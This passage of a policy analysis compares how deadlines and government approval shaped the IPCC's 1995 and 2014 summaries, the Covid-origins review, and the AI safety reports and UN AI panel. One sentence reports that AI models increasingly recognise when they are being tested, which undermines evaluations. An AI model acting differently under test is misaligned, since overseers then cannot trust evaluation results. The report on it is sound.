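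Even before the data were final, NASA had announced that they would be used in the protocol review due in 1990 under Article 6. That review led to the phase-out agreed in London, and later reviews expanded the list of controlled substances from eight to more than 90. Because governments knew when they would look at the evidence again, they could sign a weaker treaty in 1987 without settling for it permanently.

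The wait still did lasting damage, because CFCs emitted in the meantime stay in the atmosphere for decades. Watson said in 1995 that, with hindsight, it would have been better to act a few years earlier at each stage. A similar wait would be much harder to justify for AI. The 33 months between the signing in Montreal and the London meeting of June 1990 are long enough for task length to double nearly five times, even at the slower of the two rates.

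### When a late result should change the text

Watson's test is useful for a panel that has closed its evidence. The panel can ask whether it would still stand by a finding if the new result turned out to be wrong. If so, it can leave the finding unchanged and mention the result in a dated note. If the finding depends on the new result, it is too early to publish it as an agreed conclusion, even if the summit's hosts want it.

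The o3 scores mostly pointed in the direction the report had already described, so a note was enough. If a late result contradicts a headline finding, a note is not enough, because delegates would read the error first and might miss the correction. Deleting the passage is quick, while rewriting it would require another round of review, and leaving a gap in the report is safer than leaving a known error in its summary.

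The threshold for including a late result should be the same whether it shows that a model is more dangerous than expected or that a safeguard works better than expected. Otherwise the late additions will bias the report and give critics a fair complaint. A panel that writes this rule down before the cut-off can point to it when a company or government asks for an exception.

Companies could also exploit a known cut-off by announcing an awkward result the day after it. There is no sign that OpenAI did this with o3. A panel can reduce the temptation by asking the main developers, shortly before it closes the evidence, which results they expect to publish before the summit. If they refuse to answer, the panel can tell its readers that it asked.

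## Wording the findings and stating confidence

After a panel stops accepting new evidence, its authors have to decide how firmly to state each finding. They hedge by using words or ratings that limit the strength of a claim. They often settle the wording in the last days before delivery, and governments may then quote it for years.

### The IPCC's scales

The IPCC gives its authors a fixed vocabulary. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues set out two scales in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, and the sixth assessment kept them.

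Confidence is a judgement about how well supported a finding is. According to the IPCC's *Technical Summary*, authors choose one of five levels, from very low to very high, based on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and how far it agrees. Likelihood is a probability, described by ten terms from exceptionally unlikely to virtually certain. The table shows four of these terms with findings from the IPCC's 2021 report, as listed in the R Street Institute's *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty is Vital to Improve Climate Literacy* (2021).

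| Term | Probability | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | The main circulation of the Atlantic Ocean will weaken this century |
| Likely | 66–100% | Human activity has contributed to more rain and snow over land since 1950 |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Land and oceans will release more carbon than they absorb by 2100 |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% | The past decade's hot extremes would have happened without human influence |

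Authors can use both scales in one sentence. The fifth assessment reported that if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled, the eventual warming was likely to be between 1.5°C and 4.5°C (high confidence), extremely unlikely to be below 1°C (high confidence) and very unlikely to be above 6°C (medium confidence). The medium rating shows that the evidence for the 6°C limit was weaker.

The IPCC's working groups have applied the scales unevenly, and journalists often repeat the terms without their definitions. Using the scales also takes time, because a team has to agree on each finding's rating as well as its wording.

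### How the AI reports word their findings

The summaries of the AI reports contain no such ratings and use words like "uncertain", "plausible" and "experts disagree" in the everyday sense. In the 2026 edition, for example, Bengio and colleagues call it plausible that AI progress will plateau by 2030 and also plausible that it will accelerate dramatically. A minister cannot tell from this whether they think one outcome is ten times as likely as the other.

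The table compares the wording of five findings in the interim report (Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, 2024) and in the summaries of the two full editions.

| Subject | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | "not yet any substantial evidence" that AI can automate sophisticated tasks | "demonstrated capabilities in low- and medium-complexity cybersecurity tasks" | attackers are "actively using general-purpose AI in their operations" |
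| Biological weapons | "no strong evidence that current general-purpose AI systems pose this risk" | "some ability to provide instructions and troubleshooting guidance" | developers "could not exclude the possibility" of helping novices |
| Loss of control | "Experts disagree about how plausible loss-of-control scenarios are" | "some consider it implausible, some consider it likely to occur" | "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks" |
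| Jobs | many economists expect losses "could be offset, possibly completely" | "offset, partly or potentially even completely" | "Economists disagree on the magnitude of future impacts" |
| Pace of progress | for some experts, a slowdown is "by far most likely" | "anything from slow to extremely rapid" | could "slow or plateau", continue or "accelerate dramatically" |

The finding on cyberattacks became firmer at each step, and the authors gave new evidence each time. By January 2025 researchers had built systems that could find and exploit some software flaws on their own. By 2026 an AI agent had identified 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in a competition that used real software, and AI companies had reported that criminals and state-linked groups were using their tools. But the authors left open in both full editions whether attackers or defenders gain more.

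The wording on biological weapons changed less obviously. In 2024 the authors reported a lack of evidence that the danger existed, and in 2026 they reported that developers lacked evidence to rule it out. Both statements could be true of the same system, yet the later one sounds much more alarming. New evidence had appeared in between, including an experiment in which an AI system sometimes wrote better plans for producing biological weapons than experts with internet access, and one company had raised its own risk rating from low to medium. But the 2026 sentence describes the companies' caution, and the authors still found it hard to judge how much the need for materials holds attackers back.

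The reassurance about jobs became weaker. Early data showed no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Both earlier summaries cite a "broad consensus" that current systems are not capable enough to cause a loss of control, while the 2026 summary states this as fact and no longer describes the range of expert opinion about the future. It adds that models have become better at recognising when someone is testing them, which makes the tests less reliable.

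The range of forecasts for the pace of progress is about as wide as it was in 2024, although the 2026 report adds scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute. All three reports were written for summits, yet some findings became firmer and others softer. New evidence explains these changes better than deadline pressure does.

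### Three effects of a deadline

Some hedging is honest, because the work is unfinished or nobody has done the research. In May 2024, Bengio's team wrote that the few available studies gave no clear evidence that AI made pathogens easier to obtain than an internet search did, and that hardly anyone had assessed larger future threats. Readers can see from this what is missing, and the next edition could supply some of it. The January 2025 edition's notes about o3 are another example. Three of the key findings have a footnote pointing to Bengio's note on the model, so readers who started with those findings were warned. The finding on hacking and biological attacks has no footnote, although Bengio linked advances like o3's to both.

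Hedging is defensive when authors disagree, have no time to find out why, and choose a phrase that nobody will object to. "Experts disagree" can be a phrase of this kind, but it isn't always. The interim report explained that views on the larger risks often differ because people have different expectations about how society will respond and how fast AI will progress. That explanation is useful to an official. If a report gives no reasons, cites nobody on either side and repeats the phrase in the next edition after the evidence has changed, its authors are probably avoiding a dispute.

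Overstatement comes from the need for a message. It is most likely in the parts people write last and for the widest audience, such as the summary, the foreword and the press release. The web page for the interim report, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, is a mild example. It said that experts had different views on whether humanity could lose control of AI with catastrophic results, but made the danger sound closer by leaving out the consensus that existing systems were not capable of this.

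Readers can often tell these effects apart by comparing the summary with the chapter behind it. A hedge that appears in both, along with a description of the missing evidence, is probably honest. One that appears only in the summary suggests that somebody added it for protection. If the summary omits a caveat from the chapter, it overstates the finding. Published drafts make the comparison much easier, as they did after the IPCC's 1995 meeting in Madrid.

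### Madrid, November 1995

In its first assessment, in 1990, the IPCC concluded that scientists were unlikely to detect human-caused climate change unequivocally for a decade or more. By 1995, climate models that included sulphate particles as well as greenhouse gases matched the observed pattern of warming much better. Chapter 8 of the second assessment covered this evidence. Its lead author, Ben Santer, presented it to about six dozen scientists in Asheville, North Carolina, in July. About a dozen of them spent nearly three hours on one paragraph of the summary.

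On 27 November, 177 delegates from 96 countries met in Madrid, with 28 of the scientists present. They had three days to agree the summary for policymakers. Houghton, the meteorologist who co-chaired the meeting, recalled in 2008 that Saudi Arabia and Kuwait led the effort to weaken the text. The two countries worked closely with the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group for the energy industry.

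The first long argument was about the studies of warming patterns. The draft described "more convincing evidence" of a human effect. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait wanted "some preliminary evidence", and had grounds for this because the draft of chapter 8 had used the word "preliminary". After an hour and a half, the meeting settled on "more convincing recent evidence".

Delegates then spent more than an hour on the main conclusion. Houghton remembers that the draft read, "The balance of evidence suggests human influence on global climate." Delegates proposed "weight" or "preponderance" in place of "balance", "indicates" in place of "suggests", and several adjectives for the influence, including "appreciable", "measurable" and "detectable". The historian Weart writes in *Madrid 1995* that "balance" was instead a concession to the Saudis and that the first draft already contained "appreciable". In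 both accounts, the British delegate suggested "discernible" very late in the evening, and the delegates applauded. Weart adds that the Saudis did not dare to object.

The interpreters went home at about eight. About a third of the delegates left then because they could no longer follow, and more left later, until only around 30 per cent of the countries remained. The meeting ended at about a quarter past midnight, shortly before the building closed.

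People at the meeting disagree about how the late finish affected the text. Houghton was relieved that there had been "no unsatisfactory compromises" and thought the result clearer and more accurate than the draft. Trenberth, a lead author, wrote in *Some impressions of the IPCC Working Group I 1995 Final (Fifth) Plenary* that Houghton had panicked, that all the wording in the last few hours was the Saudis', and that they would have been happy with no document at all. He had wanted one heading to state that particles from human activity tend to mask global warming. The agreed heading stated that they "tend to produce negative radiative forcings", which is correct but means nothing to most ministers.

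Neither man is a neutral witness, since Houghton was defending a meeting he had chaired and Trenberth had lost arguments there. But their accounts are consistent if the deadline affected passages differently. The objectors could wear the others down on minor headings, where few people cared enough to resist. Exhaustion helped the majority on the sentence everybody was watching, because a country that refused a phrase the whole room had just applauded would have been blamed for failure. An extra day would have kept more countries in the room, but it would probably not have satisfied the objectors, who had stayed away from the small groups set up to resolve the wording.

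The small groups persuaded at least one sceptic. Edwards and Schneider (1997), in *The 1995 IPCC Report*, describe how a Kenyan delegate first proposed dropping chapter 8, then spent hours with its authors in a drafting group and told the full meeting that he no longer objected. Schneider, a climate scientist, was in that group, so this is partly a participant's account.

The agreed sentence was cautious. It ends a paragraph made up mostly of caveats, and "balance of evidence" suggests only slightly better than even odds. Schneider himself estimated an 80 to 90 per cent chance that the century's warming was not natural variability, which the IPCC would now call "likely". In 2001 the IPCC called it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. It raised this to "very likely" in 2007 and, for human influence as a whole, to "extremely likely" in 2013. By 2021 it was calling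 human influence on warming unequivocal. According to a US Department of Energy summary, later studies of warming patterns confirmed the 1995 conclusion.

### The dispute over chapter 8

In Madrid, governments approved the summary line by line but only "accepted" the chapters as a whole. Santer revised chapter 8 in early December, in response to written comments and the discussion in Madrid, and nobody reviewed the final version. The full IPCC accepted the assessment in Rome later that month.

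The Global Climate Coalition (1996) compared the published chapter with the draft of 9 October 1995 and accused the IPCC of "scientific cleansing". On 12 June 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, repeated the charge in the *Wall Street Journal*, writing that he had never seen a more disturbing corruption of peer review. His article appeared a few weeks before a climate conference in Geneva, where the United States announced that it would support binding limits on emissions.

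The critics were pointing to real changes. The October draft included a statement that no study had yet attributed any of the observed change to human causes, and the published chapter omitted it. The draft answered "We do not know" to the question of when scientists would be able to make that attribution unambiguously, while the published chapter called any answer "subjective".

In *Revisions to Chapter 8*, Santer (1996) replied that the rules required authors to respond to comments and that he had made the changes for clarity. The draft had mixed up detection (showing that a change is unusual) with attribution (showing what caused it). He also pointed out that the critics had cut off the rest of the published passage, which said that few scientists would claim completely unambiguous attribution. The chapter still devoted more than four pages to uncertainties. He had removed the concluding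 summary because no other chapter had two summaries, and had moved about half of it elsewhere.

This is a good defence of the chapter as a whole, though Santer did not justify every deletion, writing that a letter was too short to do so. The journal *Nature* found the lobby group's analysis politically motivated and mostly false, but thought the edits might have subtly shifted the chapter towards the report's overall conclusions. Edwards and Schneider found that the IPCC's rules neither allowed nor prohibited changes after acceptance. No member government supported the complaint.

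The October draft concluded that the results "point towards a human influence on climate", which is about as strong as the sentence agreed in Madrid, so the deadline did not lead to an overstated headline. It did harm because Santer had to make sensitive edits in the short gap between the Madrid meeting, where delegates had discussed the chapter, and the Rome meeting, where the full IPCC accepted it without another review. Publishing a list of the changes with a reason for each would have taken Santer a day or two, but he instead spent most of the following summer answering accusations.

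### Do assessments lean towards caution?

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue that the IPCC tends to underestimate climate change, although critics have accused it of exaggerating. They reviewed earlier comparisons of IPCC projections with what later happened, and interviewed ozone scientists and specialists on the West Antarctic ice sheet between 2008 and 2011. The clearest example is sea level. In 2001 the IPCC projected a rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, while the actual rise from 1993 to 2006 was 3.3 millimetres a year. Warming was within the projected range. The researchers attribute the bias to scientists valuing restraint and fearing a false alarm more than a missed one, which they call "erring on the side of least drama".

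In one of their cases, satellites showed parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than models predicted while the IPCC was writing its 2007 report. Studies with rough estimates of the effect were not published in time for the report's deadline. The IPCC authors knew of some of the results but left future acceleration of the ice out of their projection of 0.18 to 0.59 metres of sea level rise by 2100. They explained the omission, but many readers probably remembered only the range. Some scientists soon published estimates of up to two metres.

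Scientists also remembered NASA's warning in February 1992 that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The weather turned warm, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman promised no more press releases until there was "a complete story to tell".

The evidence for a general bias is weaker than these stories suggest. The comparisons cover only a few quantities and partly use the same data. The IPCC's first report projected too much warming, and on hurricanes the IPCC went slightly further than a later expert group. Brysse and colleagues also concede that there may be several causes, and gaps in knowledge could explain some of the shortfall without any fear of drama. Even if the tendency is real, a reader cannot use it to tell which finding is too weak or by how much.

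*Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019) counts the confidence and likelihood terms in the physical science report of the IPCC's fifth assessment. The IPCC prints these terms in italics, so the team could find all 3,191 of them. In the summary for policymakers, 59 per cent of the confidence ratings were medium or lower, and 58 per cent of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely", the least certain terms in common use. The highest ratings made up at most 8 per cent in any part of the report. The team called this tone "remarkably conservative", given how strongly scientists agree that humans are changing the climate.

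The count shows that authors often use the middle of the scale, but not that they should have used the top. Scientists agree about the main cause of warming, but most of the ratings are for narrower questions, such as trends in one region, where medium confidence may be right. IPCC authors can also state the best-established findings as facts, without a rating, and the count misses these. Showing that authors are too cautious would require checking whether findings rated "likely" turned out to be true much more often than about 66 to 90 per cent of the time.

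The interim AI report's findings on cyberattacks and biological weapons shifted towards greater danger within 21 months. This shift is not clear evidence of the same caution in the original wording, which may have been correct in May 2024, because the AI systems had also changed.

### Ninety days on the origins of Covid-19

On 26 May 2021 President Biden gave the US intelligence agencies 90 days to report on where the virus that causes Covid-19 came from. They delivered on time, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published an unclassified summary on 27 August. The agencies agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a biological weapon, but disagreed about how it first infected people. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured natural exposure to an infected animal, with low confidence. One, later identified as the FBI, favoured a laboratory accident,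 with moderate confidence, and three could not choose between the two explanations.

"Low confidence" means much the same in an intelligence report as it does at the IPCC. It means that the sources are thin, fragmentary or hard to corroborate, not that the conclusion is probably false. The agencies also named what they lacked, such as clinical samples and data on the earliest cases in Wuhan, and expected no firmer answer without new information. By the tests above, this is honest hedging. A panel that needed a single message might have averaged the views into something like "probably natural" and hidden the disagreement.

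Later reviews suggest that a longer deadline would not have settled the question, because the agencies lacked data that more time would not have obtained. In 2023 the Energy Department moved from undecided to a laboratory origin, with low confidence. The CIA did the same in January 2025, reportedly after re-examining existing intelligence. An expert group convened by the World Health Organization concluded in June 2025 that the available evidence favoured a spread from animals, but could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the data the group had requested. Nearly four years of further work changed several opinions but left most of the confidence levels low.

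### 270 days on open models

In an executive order of 30 October 2023, Biden gave the Commerce Department 270 days to report on AI models whose weights anyone can download. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency within the department, asked for public comments in February 2024 and published its report on 30 July, four days after the period ended. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting such models or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it regularly and be ready to act if the risks grew.

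The advice to keep watching is more than a way of avoiding a decision, because it sets out what the government should monitor and what it could do in response. But waiting is risky with open models because nobody can recall the weights after release, so monitoring works only if the warning comes before a dangerous model is released.

A few more months would have made little difference, because the most important evidence did not yet exist. Several companies added safeguards against biological misuse to new models in 2025. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues note that users can remove safeguards more easily from open models and that misuse of these models is harder to trace, but that they greatly benefit researchers and companies with few resources. They do not recommend a policy. An American panel reporting in early 2026 would have had better reasons for concern than one reporting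 in July 2024, but it would still have had to weigh them against those benefits.

Political events overtook the advice first. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That July, his administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open models but also called for evaluations of the national security risks of the most advanced systems.

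## Review and approval by governments

Governments have varying control over the assessments they commission. At the IPCC, government delegates must agree on every sentence of a report's summary. Governments could only comment on the International AI Safety Report, and the UN Panel publishes without their approval.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report, 2026 edition | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
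| What governments see before release | Second draft of the report with the summary, then the final draft of the summary | One consolidated draft, through experts they nominated | No draft, as far as the founding resolution shows |
| Who decides on the text | All governments by consensus (summary only) | The writing team and its chair | The Panel's members |
| What an objecting government can do | Block a sentence of the summary | Comment through its nominee | Speak to the co-chairs in the General Assembly, up to twice a year |

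### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

Governments go through the summary line by line, but not the chapters. Under the rules of the IPCC (2013), accepting the chapters means only that governments consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced.

Under the rules, experts normally have eight weeks, and at least six, to review the first draft. Governments receive that draft for information only. They then have at least eight weeks to comment on the second draft and the first version of the summary, and each government sends one combined set of comments. After another revision, governments comment in writing on the summary alone.

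The final steps are much quicker. According to *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024), the drafting team has about two weeks to work in the last comments, and delegates often receive the new text a day or even an hour before the session opens. The co-chairs time the release carefully, because releasing the text early gives governments time to form firm positions and releasing it late leads to complaints at the start of the session.

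A session usually lasts about five days. The sentence under discussion appears on a screen, delegates propose changes, and the relevant chapter's authors judge whether the sentence would still fit the evidence with each change. The chair sends disputed passages to small groups, which work in English and bring a new version back to the full meeting.

About 30 governments do most of the talking. In the three main sessions of the sixth assessment, the EU and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59 per cent of the recorded interventions. Many countries send only one delegate, who cannot attend two small-group meetings at the same time.

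Chris Field, who co-chaired the IPCC's 2014 report on impacts, said in Associated Press' *UN climate report balances science and politics* (2014) that scientists can move findings into or out of a summary, while governments can only move them out. This is a little too simple, because governments also ask for extra material from the chapters. Hughes recalls in *Inside the political struggle at the IPCC* that the 2022 summary on cutting emissions grew from 31 pages to 53 during approval, and that the session overran by two days.

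### Why the closing time helps objectors

If delegates cannot agree on a sentence by the end of the session, the chair cannot put it to a vote or leave it in. The meeting still has to produce a summary, so the sentence is removed. A government that wants it removed can therefore succeed by refusing to agree, while those who want to keep it have to find a compromise in time. Missing the deadline often hurts only those who want to keep the sentence, whereas it hurt both sides in the bargaining experiments described earlier.

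Hughes describes several ways delegates can use up the time. They can object to line after line, reopen passages that the meeting has already approved, or stay away from a small group and then reject its text because they were not there, though small delegations often really cannot attend. Some chairs start slowly to earn the delegates' trust and press harder once everyone feels the time running out. Others put the most contested passages first. Leaving these until the end can badly delay approval, as it did in 2007, when the session on climate impacts ran through the night into an extra day.

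Objecting alone is risky for a government. IPCC rules allow the meeting to record a dissenting view, and in Madrid in 1995 Saudi Arabia dropped an objection when it would have been the only country named in a footnote. Governments that object together are in a much stronger position, as they were in Berlin.

### Berlin, April 2014

In the spring of 2014, governments were negotiating a new climate agreement, which they planned to conclude in Paris at the end of 2015. One of the hardest questions was how to divide the work of cutting emissions between rich countries and fast-growing ones. The IPCC's report on cutting emissions was due for approval in Berlin from 7 to 12 April, about a week after delegates had finished the report on impacts in Yokohama.

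Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) describes in detail the session, which 107 countries attended. The draft summary, nearly 40 pages long, sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups and showed how each group's emissions had changed. Its authors said that income was the most important determinant of emissions among the indicators they had assessed, and that researchers commonly use it. *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics* (Pidcock, 2014) reports that the material showed emissions from industrialised countries had begun to level off in the previous decade, while those from upper-middle-income countries had grown rapidly.

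A number of developing countries objected. They feared that negotiators would use the income groups in the Paris talks, and that a focus on present income would draw attention away from the emissions that rich countries had built up over a century or more. They also argued that the authors' method, which assigned each country to a group by its income at one point in time, could distort the trends. Third World Resurgence, the magazine of the Third World Network, reports that India, China, Saudi Arabia, Brazil, Botswana and others also considered income groups inconsistent with the IPCC's usual practice. Some countries proposed dividing countries into developed and developing, or into the five regions used in the chapters. The authors replied that this would hide the poorest countries, whose emissions were still low.

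A contact group argued about this over three days. On the last day the authors offered to keep nearly the same groups but remove the word "income" everywhere except in a footnote on methods. Several countries refused. On Friday evening Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the three co-chairs, told the full meeting that there was no agreement and proposed deleting the figures.

Delegates removed four of them:

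- carbon dioxide emissions by region
- greenhouse gas emissions by income group
- trends in greenhouse gas emissions by income group
- carbon dioxide from fossil fuels by income group, counted both where people burned the fuel and where they consumed the goods

The contact group could not agree on substitute wording either, so two paragraphs and part of a third were also deleted. One country asked for at least a reference to the chapters that supported the deleted text. China, India, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Egypt and others opposed this, and delegates deleted the two references to sections that discussed income groups. Anyone who read only the summary would hardly have known that the chapters covered income groups.

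Other disputed findings from the same week fared better.

| Draft finding | Objection or request | Approved summary |
|---|---|---|
| Burning fossil fuels caused 80% of emissions growth from 2000 to 2010 | Saudi Arabia and others wanted the period to start in 1970 | About 78% from fossil fuels and industry for 1970–2010, and a similar share for 2000–2010 |
| Keeping warming below 2°C implies emission cuts of 40–70% by 2050 | Several developing countries called the numbers prescriptive | Numbers kept, with figures for less ambitious targets added |
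| About 1,100 of the 2,000 billion tonnes of CO2 emitted since 1750 came in the last 40 years | China questioned the high confidence rating | "About half", with high confidence but no tonnages |
| Ending fossil fuel subsidies could cut emissions significantly, at negative social cost | Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Egypt and Venezuela wanted the sentence removed | Sentence kept without "significant" or the point about cost |
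| Ten countries emitted about 70% of CO2 in 2010 (in an earlier draft only) | Germany wanted it restored | Left out, because delegates did not agree |

In the first four rows, authors could satisfy the objectors by adding a time period or some scenarios, or by dropping a few words. No such change would work for the country groups, because each way of grouping countries suggested a different answer about who should do more. Three days of talks had not changed that, and a fourth probably would not have either. But the closing time determined how the disagreement ended. With more time, the authors might have shown two groupings side by side and explained what each one hid.

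A contact group also removed almost 75 per cent of the section on international cooperation in about two hours, according to Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist and one of the section's lead authors. He wrote that the group made the cuts because governments would approve only text that made none of them uncomfortable.

The chapters and the longer Technical Summary kept all the deleted material. When the meeting accepted them on Saturday, Saudi Arabia, supported by Iraq, Venezuela, Malaysia, India, Egypt and others, expressed "substantial disagreement" with the income groups there as well. In July some of the authors published the deleted figures in the journal *Science*.

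### How participants interpreted the cuts

*Science* printed the figures alongside commentaries by IPCC authors who disagreed about what had gone wrong. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi, who had worked on the report, argued in *Getting serious about categorizing countries* that income correlated most strongly with emissions growth and that the cuts had removed other useful information, such as the effect of trade. Victor objected that a few countries could block findings that many scientists had agreed on after years of work and review. He told Howard (2014), in *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies*, that ideally he would separate diplomats and scientists more firmly, but he could not imagine governments agreeing to it. He advised the public to look to national assessments for the most controversial subjects.

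Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014), in *Political implications of data presentation*, rejected this remedy. They were also IPCC authors, and thought the charge of government overreach rested on a "misleadingly simple interpretation". In their view, approval gives governments a stake in the summary, and a more insulated process would produce one more technical report that governments could ignore. They wanted scientists and officials to talk more and start earlier.

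Victor doubted that earlier talks would have helped, because almost none of the 38,000 review comments had hinted at the fight in Berlin. He may be right about the income groups, but Hughes reprints government comments on the final draft that clearly show the wider quarrel. Some governments demanded more on the historical responsibility of rich countries, while others wanted more on the growing emissions of poorer ones. Governments had already fought over country categories when they approved the outline years before. The authors therefore had some warning, which supports the case for earlier talks, although such talks would not have reduced the interests at stake.

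Edenhofer, who had chaired much of the session, took a position between the two. In *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), published by his research institute, PIK, he denied that governments had written the summary but warned that the IPCC would become less relevant if it could not find a way to present assessments of climate policy in approved texts.

### The case for approval

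Approval makes it harder for a government to disown a finding later. A delegation that has spent a week agreeing on the wording cannot easily tell its negotiating partners that the science is one-sided. Even Victor said that a firm IPCC statement, such as that humans are responsible for most of the changes in the climate, reflects tremendous consensus. Approval also makes officials read the report. Governments that take the process seriously consult experts across several ministries before their delegations arrive.

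Approving a summary seems to commit governments to the wording of its findings, and much less to acting on them. The usual example is the Katowice conference of 2018, where four countries refused to welcome the 1.5°C report two months after governments had approved its summary. But according to Hughes, the four worried that their approval would look like an endorsement of the 1.5°C goal, which suggests they thought approval mattered.

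The benefit is also uneven. In an IPCC survey, six of the 19 developing countries and economies in transition that replied had not organised a government review of the third or fourth assessment. A government that has not studied the text has less of a stake in it. But approval gives countries with few authors some influence. The United States, Germany and the United Kingdom supplied 34 per cent of the authors who drafted the summaries in the fifth and sixth assessments, so the approval session is many other governments' best chance to affect how a report describes them.

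### Comment without a veto: the Expert Advisory Panel

The International AI Safety Report gives governments much less control. Bengio and colleagues state that the Expert Advisory Panel for the 2026 edition gave "technical feedback only". The writers decided which comments to use. The deadline worked against objectors, because the writers' version stayed in if a government's nominee and the writers still disagreed by then.

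Governments may influence a report even without a veto. Crippa and Bayer (2026) argue in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, based on government comments on the IPCC's latest mitigation summary, that shared nationality between authors and governments can bias a report. Outsiders can look for such effects at the IPCC because its rules require it to publish drafts, comments and the authors' responses once a report is final. Bengio and colleagues' description of their own process includes neither a commitment to publish these documents nor a minimum review period. Publishing the comments would take little effort and would let readers check the assurance that no government shaped the content.

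Governments that cannot block a text can still decline to take part. The 2026 edition lists 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN as having nominated members of its advisory panel. The list includes China, India and Saudi Arabia but not the United States, which took part in the 2025 edition. It comes with no explanation. The absence of the United States is consistent with the position its government took at the Paris summit a year earlier, but this connection is inferred from the timing and does not show whether the government objected to anything in the draft.

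Researchers at Stanford, Princeton, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and other US institutions wrote or advised on the second edition, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among its reviewers. The report therefore still drew on knowledge from the country where many of the leading developers are based. It did lose a government that might have felt some obligation to the findings, but that obligation was already weak because governments did not have to approve the report.

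### The UN negotiation over independence

Before creating the AI Panel, UN member states argued about how much control governments should have over it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that the bloc wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel on administration and governance. It also wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts. Richer states "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Because Oweke represented one side, the other might describe the proposal as less modest, but it evidently fell well short of line-by-line approval.

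The IPCC helps explain these positions. Developing countries have used its approval process to challenge texts written largely by authors from richer countries. The UN panel has no government channel, so developing countries depend on the choice of its 40 members. Richer states, which supply most of the authors in such bodies, lose less if governments have no say.

An early UN draft, from March 2025, proposed a committee of 40 people elected by the General Assembly to advise in a personal capacity, and a separate group of 20 experts chosen by the Secretary-General. Governments settled on a single panel of 40 experts. They agreed more easily on keeping technology companies and the UN's own agencies from steering its work, although Oweke points out that four of the 40 members hold their main jobs at large US technology firms.

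Governments also left the Panel's rules of procedure undefined. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of all member states decides how experts prepare reports and handle conflicts of interest. The UN resolution does not specify how the Panel should set such rules. This gives the Panel's members freedom, but a government that dislikes a finding can more easily attack their method if nobody agreed on it beforehand.

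### Choices for an organiser

Full IPCC review is hard to fit into a yearly schedule. The minimum periods for its three rounds of comment add up to 22 weeks, about half of the ten months between the UN Panel's first two reports, not counting the time needed to search the literature and revise drafts. Asking governments to comment faster would hurt the small administrations that already struggle to keep up.

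A better option for AI may be to change what happens when governments do not agree. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggests that a council of 40 elected states should review the yearly report. The experts' text would stand unless a two-thirds majority voted to change it, though any member state could add a footnote of dissent. A small group of objectors could then no longer get its way by delaying until the deadline, but it could still add so many footnotes that the summary became hard to read. A large majority could also overrule the scientists, whereas IPCC authors can usually block a change by showing that it contradicts the chapter.

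If organisers keep consensus, a rule agreed at the start could require that every passage delegates delete be replaced by a reference to the chapter that contains it. The Berlin objectors would have found such a rule harder to oppose before they knew which passages it would cover. Organisers who want only comments should set a minimum comment period and publish the comments with the authors' answers.

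### Signs that approval changed the substance

The best evidence of what governments changed is the draft that went into the meeting. When the IPCC's Berlin summary came out, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, could identify cuts because somebody had leaked an earlier version to the press. The IPCC publishes its drafts after the report is final, so anyone can now make the same comparison without a leak.

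The finished summary may show no sign of deletions. In Berlin, after a chart of emissions by region was deleted, the authors renumbered the remaining figures, so a chart of emissions by economic sector became the second figure in its place. Readers can look for omissions by listing the main findings in the Technical Summary or the opening pages of each chapter and checking which are missing from the finished summary. An omission is more suspicious if it concerns a subject that governments are about to negotiate, and less so if the authors rated the finding as weak.

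Reservations in the meeting's record and changes to the chapters are also clues. The reservations show where agreement was weak. IPCC rules allow substantive changes to a chapter after acceptance only to make it consistent with the summary, and authors have to list them. The official record of the Berlin session shows that the IPCC noted such changes when it accepted the summary.

Altered wording is weaker evidence of political interference. Field found many government interventions "incredibly helpful" in making the text clearer, and an adjective may be cut because it was wrong. It is more concerning if a number is missing from the summary but the chapter still gives it with high confidence.

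## Checking a finished report: the UN panel's first, of July 2026

Readers of a finished assessment rarely see its drafts, but they can usually use the published text, the launch statements and the authors' account of their work to judge whether a deadline shaped it.

| Check | Question | Possible sign of a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long did the authors have, and how much of that did they spend writing? | They wrote most of the text in the last few weeks |
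| Coverage | Does the report deal with everything in its mandate? | Some subjects get only a paragraph or a promise |
| Evidence | How new are the sources, and who produced them? | Citation errors, or company figures that nobody has checked |
| Disagreement | Can readers see where experts differ, and why? | A varied group presents a single view |
| Outside review | Who read the text before publication? | The authors name no outside reviewers |
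| Launch | Do the speakers claim more than the text supports? | Caveats disappear |
| Deferral | What have the authors put off, and until when? | Promises without dates |

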